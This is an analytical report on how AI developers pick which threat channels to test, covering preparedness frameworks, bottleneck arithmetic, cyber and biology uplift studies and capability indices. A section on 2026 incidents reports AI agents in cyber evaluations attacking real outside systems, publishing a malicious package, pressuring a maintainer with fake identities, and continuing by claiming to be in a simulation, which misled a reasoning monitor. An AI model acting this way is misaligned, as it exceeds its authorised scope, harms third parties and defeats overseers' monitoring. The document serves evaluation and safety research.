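OpenAI has published its rules for deciding which channels get this effort. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from the belief that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. By severe harm the company means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It makes a capability a Tracked Category, which it measures for every covered release, if the risk meets five criteria:

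- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: a plausible threat model in the area reaches the level of harm above.
- *Net new*: the same outcome is not already possible, at that scale or cost or for that actor, with older tools such as those of 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

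OpenAI judges that biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria, which date from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But in November it was still using the framework's levels to rate a new model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The 2025 criteria therefore appear to remain in force.

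OpenAI has given reasons for several of the gaps in its published tests. In a footnote, it says that biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritises biology tests and uses them as indicators for the combined biological and chemical category. The lack of tests labelled as chemistry is therefore deliberate. OpenAI does not track self-replication because it considers its threat models for that risk too immature. It dropped persuasion because it thinks the risk does not fit its criteria and many of the remedies lie with society at large.

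OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, would stop most attempts anyway. The first reason, unlike the second, is only about the difficulty of testing. A channel can be impossible to measure and still be dangerous, so the "measurable" criterion is useful for planning tests but a poor guide to which channels are dangerous. OpenAI makes some allowance for this by listing nuclear and radiological risks, self-replication and three other areas as Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and better tests. The last criterion also works against slow harms, since a manipulation campaign that did its damage over many years would qualify only if the damage counted as irremediable.

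Even in its tracked channels, OpenAI doesn't test everything in depth. Every covered model goes through automated tests with preset warning levels. The company's safety advisory group can ask for further evidence from "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or long sessions with human experts. If a model stays below the warning levels, the group can skip the deep dives. This saves resources, but an ability the automated tests miss may never get a deep dive.

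### The bottleneck argument

Within a channel, the best reason for concentrating on one ability is arithmetical. Suppose every route to some harm needs three steps, A, B and C, and an actor who fails at any of them fails altogether. The chance of success is then

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

None of these factors can be larger than 1, so their product can't be larger than the smallest of them. If an actor with the model's help completes B only 2% of the time, the whole attempt succeeds at most 2% of the time, even if A and C are certain. With A at 90% and C at 50%, it succeeds 0.9% of the time. The steps don't have to be independent, because each factor already accounts for the steps before it.

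An evaluator who knows that B is at 2% therefore has little to gain from testing A and C. A better model that raised A from 90% to 100% would move the overall chance only from 0.9% to 1%, while one that raised B from 2% to 40% would move it to 18%. This argument for skipping A and C holds only while B is the bottleneck. If B is at 60%, the ceiling on the overall chance is too high to reassure anyone, and C has become the hardest step.

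The 2% also has to be the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, because repeated attempts make success more likely than a single try does, as in the earlier lateral-movement example.

The conclusion depends on three conditions. One is that every route to the harm goes through B. An attacker who buys stolen passwords, for example, may not need to find a flaw in the software. If a second route offers a 10% chance of success, the total could be as high as 12%, and even a perfect test of B would not detect the added risk. Evaluators can list the routes they know about, but they can't prove that the list is complete.

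Another condition is that no other tool or person supplies B. Canal's prices show how easily this can fail in cyber. If an unknown software flaw costs $100,000, a model that can't find one gives little protection against a well-funded criminal group, which can buy the flaw and use the model for the rest of the attack. CSIS compares an actor's existing resources to the rungs of a ladder, to which AI adds more. An ordinary person can't get enriched uranium from a chatbot, however much it knows about enrichment. A state with trained staff and civilian nuclear facilities already has many of the resources it needs, but may lack specialised knowledge. Because the same step can be a bottleneck for one actor and trivial for another, CSIS wants evaluators to specify the actor before they measure what a model adds.

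The remaining condition is that the test does not understate the model's ability at B. The argument needs an upper bound on that ability, but OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. Chance also affects the result. If a model succeeds once in fifty attempts, its measured success rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 11%. More attempts, better tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse would all make the estimate more trustworthy. Bottleneck reasoning therefore lets evaluators test fewer abilities, but they have to test each one much more thoroughly.

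### Finding the hard steps in a cyberattack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to locate the bottlenecks in cyberattacks. They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of major incidents. From these they picked seven typical kinds of attack that are common or severe and where AI seemed likely to help, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They then divided attacks into seven phases, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final aim.

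To find out which phases are costly, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert estimated the days of labour and direct spending that each phase of two attacks would need if a median cyber expert at Google did the work without AI. A second expert checked or commented on every case. The researchers priced the labour using a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any phase that needed at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

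| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Final actions | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

SolarWinds pulls up the figure for final actions, which falls to 11% without it.

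These are not bottlenecks in the strict sense of the arithmetic above, because attackers do not usually fail at a phase that takes a tenth of the budget. An average attack in the table also has two or three such phases. If a model gave no help with weaponisation but made every other phase free, the cost of an average attack would still fall by almost two thirds. A model can therefore score poorly in the most expensive phase and still make attacks much cheaper, so evaluators have to test several phases.

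Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges from a private library at Pattern Labs, the firm where Gekker and colleagues work. Because the challenges were private, the model was less likely to have seen them in training. Each challenge targeted at least one bottleneck skill, and experts sorted them into four levels of difficulty. The model received the attacker's goal, some details of the environment and a command line, and it passed if it found a hidden piece of text within 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

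Its success varied by skill. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. A single cyber score of 22% would have hidden this variation, which is one argument for testing in depth. But the groups are small. The percentages fit counts of 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, so one more success at gathering information would have doubled that rate.

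Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that existing cyber evaluations focus on exploitation and neglect reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access after the first break-in), where they think AI shows significant potential. The evidence differs by phase. Reconnaissance is expensive, so help there would matter, but the model was poor at it. Evasion was the model's best skill, but the researchers place it mainly in the installation and command-and-control phases, which have the lowest estimated costs in the table. Those estimates may be low only because they assume a Google expert. Someone with less training might find staying hidden very hard, and would then gain the most from a model that is good at it.

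The finding complicates the case for depth. Evaluators had already concentrated on one part of cyber, which accounts for about a tenth of an attacker's costs in these estimates. The comparison is rough because the exploitation challenges include developing exploits, and some of that work may belong under weaponisation. Testing a few things thoroughly works only if someone has first checked that they are the right things, which requires surveying the whole channel.

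Bottlenecks can also disappear quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities, though the limit of 30 commands may have led them to underestimate it. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An evaluator who had relied on models being weak at exploitation to limit the danger would have to start again with the other phases.

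### Novices in a real laboratory

In biology, researchers have measured whether a model helps people finish the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. The participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block some dangerous requests.

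For eight weeks the participants worked in an equipped laboratory with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI models. Together, their tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was a type used in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

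Written tests would have suggested a much larger effect. The researchers had picked these models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, and leading models outperform experts on some of them. But benchmark questions are written by experts who know what to ask, whereas the novices had to come up with their own questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, so participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but got them right no more often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The written test measured step A of the bottleneck argument, knowing what to do, while most participants failed at a later step.

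A written test can also miss danger, as with Ackerman and colleagues' hypothetical model, whose few correct answers add up to usable instructions. The trial provides some evidence of help that written questions might not capture. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage, and the group finished the cell task about six days sooner on average. About 60% of its members uploaded images for the models to analyse, a kind of help that a text-only benchmark doesn't test.

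The trial also showed how hard it is to identify the bottleneck in advance. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people normally learn sterile technique and how to judge cell health from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet-only group succeeded. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. An evaluator who followed expert opinion and tested only cell growing would have studied a step that most novices could complete without AI.

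The result is imprecise. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a completion rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The models may have greatly reduced the completion rate or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the lower actual rates left the trial with little statistical power. If AI had truly doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

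The researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is more likely than not and a tripling is unlikely. This analysis is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers chose it after seeing the data.

They also warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The laboratory made the task easier by supplying equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. But participants couldn't ask another person for help or study between sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Newer models may help more, and the same models may help a trained biologist more.

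*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends such trials where other tests don't show how much a model would help different actors, and biology seems to be a clear example. But they are far too slow to run before every release. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A rough calculation suggests that, at the completion rates they observed, a trial would need about 450 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. That is nearly six times as many per group as in their trial.

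## The case for testing every plausible channel

Even a trial of that size would cover only biology. A developer could find that a model gives novices no help at the laboratory bench, and still release it when it helps criminals break into a hospital's network. Failing at any one step stops an attacker on that route, but harm can still come through another, so there is reason to test every plausible channel.

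Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply similar reasoning to human extinction and other permanent catastrophes. They split each path to catastrophe into a series of transitions. They argue that blocking an essential transition lowers the risk of that path, but that a claim about overall risk also requires examining the other paths and any weaknesses the paths share. Their analysis is conceptual, and they don't assign probabilities to the paths.

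### One dangerous channel is enough

Suppose a model has M plausible threat channels, and in each there is a probability p that its ability exceeds the capability threshold. Suppose also that the channels are independent, so a result in one gives no information about the others. The chance that the model is below the threshold in a given channel is 1 − p, and the chance that it is below the threshold in all of them is (1 − p)^M. The chance that at least one channel is dangerous is therefore

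1 − (1 − p)^M.

With five channels at 10% each, this comes to 41%. If evaluators test one channel perfectly and find no danger, four channels remain and the chance falls only to 34%. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

| Channels tested perfectly and found safe (of five) | Chance that at least one channel is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 10% |
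| 5 | 0% |

The first test lowers the risk by under 7 percentage points and the last by 10. Clearing a channel lowers the risk by the chance that it was the only dangerous one left, and that chance grows as evaluators clear the others. If every test costs the same, a developer who pays for two of the five has spent 40% of the cost of full testing and removed about a third of the risk.

The formula also shows that a reassuring result in one channel gives little reassurance about the overall risk. A decision maker might accept a 5% chance of danger in biology. Accepting 5% in each of five channels means a 23% chance that at least one is dangerous. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the chance in each channel would have to be about 1%.

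Supporters of depth can object that the chance of at least one dangerous channel is the wrong measure. The expected number of dangerous channels falls by 0.1 with each clean test, from 0.5 to zero, so by that measure the last test is worth no more than the first. The channels may also carry very different risks. If the chance of danger is 30% for biology and 5% for each of the other four, the overall chance is 43%, and a perfect test that finds no danger in biology lowers it to 19%. That one test removes more than half of the overall chance, although 19% is still a lot to leave unexamined. The 41% figure also assumes that the channels are independent, and it is too high if dangerous abilities tend to occur together.

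Research on software permissions offers a rough analogy. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that a full test exposed a hole in 99% of simulated 200-tool catalogues. It also found that testing only one outgoing channel under-reports the problem whenever the errors lie in other channels.

### Anthropic's promise and what became of it

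For a time, Anthropic promised nearly full coverage. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company had to show before it could treat a new model as safely below a capability threshold. Under the first requirement, "threat model mapping", Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most consequential threat models, including the actors, attack pathways, bottlenecks and types of harm. The same requirement obliged it to argue convincingly that its tests left out no threat model carrying substantial risk.

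If Anthropic couldn't make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. This rule partly answers the objection that many shallow tests give false comfort. A shallow test wasn't enough to rule out a channel, because the policy also required strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. Anthropic had to test versions of the model without safety training and check that any failure was due to the model's lack of ability, not a fault in the test.

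Shallow tests are still useful when a model succeeds at them, because success proves that the model has the tested capability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. A quick test in each of ten channels can therefore show evaluators where to look harder. A model's failure at a quick test doesn't prove that it is safe, and a developer can avoid false comfort by marking the channels where it fails "unresolved".

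But that caution has drawbacks. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that there might be a substantial period when it couldn't rule out the risk even though a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold. Each extra channel adds another chance of this happening, and another chance of a false alarm. If a model is safe in all ten channels and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%.

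The promise also applied only "for each capability threshold", and version 2.2 had thresholds in just two areas, CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list for continuing assessment, without a threshold. It left out persuasion because it believed the capability was not yet well enough understood. On the most natural reading, then, Anthropic promised to examine every serious path to a CBRN weapon or to automated AI research, but not paths to harm through hacking or manipulation. Even perfect compliance would therefore have left the sort of gap described in the five-channel calculation.

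Not every model required a full assessment. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that standard if its improvement on automated tests in risk-relevant domains was equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Other models needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

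In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, but on risk identification, the part that concerns coverage, it scored 26%, behind OpenAI's 32%.

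Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to a process for discovering risk domains not already on its list, and all scored between 0 and 10% on this. Anthropic had thus promised to argue that it had missed no important threat model, but had not committed to a method of looking for new domains. Nine of the companies monitored two to four domains, and most gave no reasons for their choice. Anthropic was one of only three companies to score above 10% for explaining what it had left out. Stelling and colleagues also write that OpenAI doesn't explain why the categories it excludes fail its criteria. That seems harsh, since OpenAI gives at least brief reasons for leaving out nuclear weapons and persuasion.

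Stelling and colleagues graded only what each company had written in its framework, not whether its processes were well designed or whether it followed them. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended expert probing of its models in 2022, but the researchers could not tell from its framework whether such work had continued. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 47% on risk identification, compared with a median of 16%, so the low scores do not show that better commitments are out of reach.

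Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without the separate chapter on capability assessment that had contained the promise. It replaced that chapter with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) says will quantify risk across all its deployed models. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of these reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat model better. Anthropic's summaries of the changes through version 3.3 don't mention a promise to evaluate every substantial threat model. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, has the same main chapters as version 3.0.

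A Risk Report could partly replace the old promise, since an outside reviewer can ask why a channel is missing, but the consequences of a gap may be different. Under version 2.2, failing to make the case led automatically to stronger safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the new policy is built on flexibility and on Anthropic making a "strong argument", and that the whole arrangement rests on trust because the company can change the contents at any time. If so, what happens when a channel goes untested now depends mainly on Anthropic's own judgement.

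### Hacking tests that exposed a different danger

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outside parties during cyber evaluations. All the evaluations were meant to measure hacking skill, but the harm, or attempted harm, came from agents' unauthorised actions, which most lists of threat channels class as loss of control.

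The intrusion into Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI attributes it mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models also communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as at odds with the goals of their tasks. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses that no human directed the intrusion. In a later statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that it needed an approach that extends beyond its Preparedness Framework, whose tracked categories are all capabilities.

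Anthropic found four incidents, all in exercises built by an outside partner in which a model had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were within bounds. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real, and an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

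In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. Researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in favour of continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

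Anthropic has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems. The company has also introduced monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and it now sets conditions for partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

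AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks, on which seven models made 122 attempts. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

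Nine of those ten runs came from the 43 that used Mythos 5 (21%), and one came from the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, although some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed. In response, AISI has restricted internet access within its cyber tests, added live monitoring, and started checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

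Better capability tests could have shown that these models were able to attack real systems, but not that they would do so without being told to. Finding that out takes a propensity test (which AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls an alignment evaluation) or an incident.

Anthropic's existing propensity tests did not reveal the danger. Anthropic already knew about milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness, which it had reported in earlier system cards. But it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. A test suite can therefore include the right channel and still miss the danger because the conditions are wrong. Covering conditions as well as channels quickly increases the number of tests. Testing five channels with and without internet access, and with solvable and unsolvable tasks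 in each case, already requires twenty tests.

The capability results could still have prevented some of the harm if evaluators had acted on them. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a cautious rule under which evaluators assume that a sufficiently capable model is misaligned. A tester following this rule would have restricted internet access before the next run after seeing strong hacking scores, even without evidence about the model's propensities. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

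The incidents also show a risk of wide testing. In all three, the testers had reduced or removed safeguards to see what the models could do, which is normal practice. Adding channels to a suite means more runs like these, and so more chances for a test to cause the harm it is meant to help prevent. This is a good reason to improve containment before widening the suite, but a weaker reason to leave a channel untested, because a model that is dangerous in that channel will be just as dangerous after release.

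### Channels that nobody has listed

AISI covers more channels than most testers. Its listed work includes biology and chemistry, cyberattack, persuasion, fraud and self-replication. In March 2026 it released a benchmark of whether agents can break out of a sandbox. But the agents in the July incident used internet access that AISI had given them to target people it hadn't expected them to approach, and none of them tried to break out.

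Evaluators can test only the channels they think of, and no list is complete (the EU Code describes its own lists as non-exhaustive). Testing "every plausible channel" therefore can't mean testing every channel. Suppose a developer has cleared all five listed channels with perfect tests, but there are ten more that nobody has thought of, each with a 1% chance of being dangerous. By the formula, the chance that at least one of those ten is dangerous is about 10%, the same as if the developer had skipped one of the original five. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that many individually unlikely dangers can matter as much as a single likelier one.

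Evaluators can look for missing channels by letting experts probe a model without a fixed list of questions. Stelling and colleagues treat this as the way to identify unknown risks. They found that Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggest in their frameworks that such probing may reveal new risks, and that NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but that no company explicitly says it intends to discover new categories. A discovery made this way is valuable because evaluators can turn it into a regular test. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on which experts took part. If 60 independent sessions turn up no new channel, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in twenty further sessions of the same kind would find one, but if the experts were all virologists, this would reveal little about new forms of fraud.

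Evaluators can learn from incident reports about dangers that experts had not imagined. Two months after its own incident, AISI published an evaluation of whether models carry out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The evaluation turned an accident into a repeatable test, and other evaluators can now use the idea.

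A good set of reports can help estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, that chance is roughly the share of past incidents that are the only ones of their kind. If 8 of 100 recorded incidents are one-offs, the chance is about 8%. The estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, which is doubtful when a more capable model arrives every few months. It also requires a fairly complete record, and incidents are easy to miss. Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but overlooked one from January that it discovered only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed harms that left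 none.

Monitoring can sometimes catch activity through a channel that nobody named in advance. AISI learned of its incident when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Monitors can also fail in the same way as tests. When Anthropic checked its systems against its own incidents, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as causing no real harm.

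After release, a developer can monitor how people use a model on its own servers and withdraw access if something goes wrong. It can't do this for a stolen copy or a model whose weights it has published. Even on its own servers, monitoring works best for harms that develop slowly or that someone can repair. Stelling and colleagues note that some harms, such as those from AI-enabled biological weapons or a loss of control over autonomous systems, could be irreversible, which leaves little opportunity to learn from a first failure. Evaluators therefore need some evidence about these dangers before release, even in channels they haven't listed. For those channels, the only evidence they have is what open-ended probing finds and how well the model does on other tasks.

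## Whether general capability can stand in for untested channels

If a single underlying ability drove performance on all tasks, a model's results on other tasks would be excellent evidence about an untested channel. A high score on a general index would be a reason for concern about every untested channel, including those nobody had thought of, and a low score would be some reassurance about all of them. Evaluators could measure the general ability with harmless questions about mathematics or programming, and save the slow, hazardous tests for the models that most needed them.

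General capability can stand in for untested channels only if it explains most of what a model can do in each one. It isn't enough that better models tend to be better at most things. If much of a model's hacking ability is unrelated to its general ability, for example, a general index will miss some dangerous models.

### Fitting one number to many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average of the scores wouldn't work, because different models have scores on different benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairings were missing. They adapted item response theory, a method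 from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams.

Each model *m* gets an ability C(m), and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty D(b) and a slope a(b). The expected score, as a fraction of full marks, is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

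The fitting procedure estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together, using only the scores. A model that does well on a test most others fail gets a higher ability estimate, and a test that weak models pass gets a lower difficulty estimate. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

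Once fitted, the curve can predict a score that nobody has measured. Suppose earlier models had taken a virology test, and the fit gave it a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Before giving the test to a new model with an ability of 150, evaluators could expect it to score about 72%. But they could do this only because other models had taken the test. A channel with no test has no estimated difficulty or slope, so the index can't predict how well any model would do in it. It can only show that a new model is more capable in general than the last one.

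Even if a single general ability determines how dangerous a model is in every channel, the channels can become dangerous at different levels of that ability. Suppose a model becomes dangerous in cyber at an ability of 150 and in biology at 165. A model at 155 is then dangerous only in cyber, so a safe result in biology is little evidence of safety in cyber. A safe result in cyber would also clear a model in biology, but evaluators can draw that conclusion only if they know which threshold is lower, and they don't know that for a channel without a test. Thresholds do seem to differ between channels, since OpenAI rates its newest models higher in cybersecurity than in AI self-improvement.

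### Deciding which models need full tests

Regulators and developers already use general capability, or computing power as a rough substitute for it, to decide how much scrutiny a model gets. The EU's AI Act assigns its strictest duties largely by training compute. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy generally reserved full assessments for models notably more capable than the last one assessed. According to an unofficial online summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic also used a version of the index in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic uses the index to decide which tests to run.

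A trigger based on general capability works only if a dangerous ability comes with a noticeable general improvement. This can fail for specialised models, which Epoch AI warns may get low index scores despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly on protein sequences might never set off the trigger, however good it became at designing toxins.

Each new flagship model is usually more capable than the last, so a sensitive trigger for further testing will go off nearly every time. This is safe but saves little work. Most of the savings come from smaller models. If a developer has fully tested a large model and found it safe in every channel, a much weaker general-purpose model from the same developer probably needs less testing, provided the large model's tests covered the right channels.

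### How closely scores move together

Ordinary benchmarks provide strong evidence for a general capability factor. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs was 0.73.

Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of its account reverses these two figures, apparently by mistake, and the account gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17.) A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. If dangerous channels behaved like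 these subjects, evaluators could infer a good deal about a model's cyber capability from a biology test.

A broad index also predicts some other abilities better than a single test does. Ho and colleagues used theirs to predict METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. So an evaluator guessing about an untested channel should probably start from a broad index rather than the score in one neighbouring channel.

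Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the general factor directly. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then looks for further sums that capture what remains. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variance. The twelve benchmarks with the most influence on it all had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, so doing better on any of them raised a model's score on the component.

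Half the variance is less than a median correlation of 0.73 might suggest. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, and the scores are standardised, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

With forty benchmarks, a correlation of 0.73 would give a share of 74%, while a share of 50% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. The two analyses used different sets of models and benchmarks, and the second filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, so their results needn't agree. Still, anyone who relies on the general factor should allow for correlations well below 0.73.

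### What a correlation of 0.68 leaves open

Suppose that scores in two channels, A and B, follow a joint normal distribution across models, with a correlation of 0.68. Among models with the same score in A, the standard deviation of scores in B is √(1 − 0.68²), or about 73%, of the standard deviation among all models. Knowing a model's score in A therefore reduces the spread of its likely scores in B by only about a quarter.

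A model that is exactly average in A has about a 9% chance of being "high in B", meaning at least one standard deviation above average. With no information about A, the chance would be 16%. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation between A and B | Spread left in B | Chance of being high in B if average in A | Chance of being high in B if one standard deviation below average in A |
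|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.43 | 90% | 13% | 6% |
| 0.68 | 73% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.79 | 61% | 5% | 0.2% |
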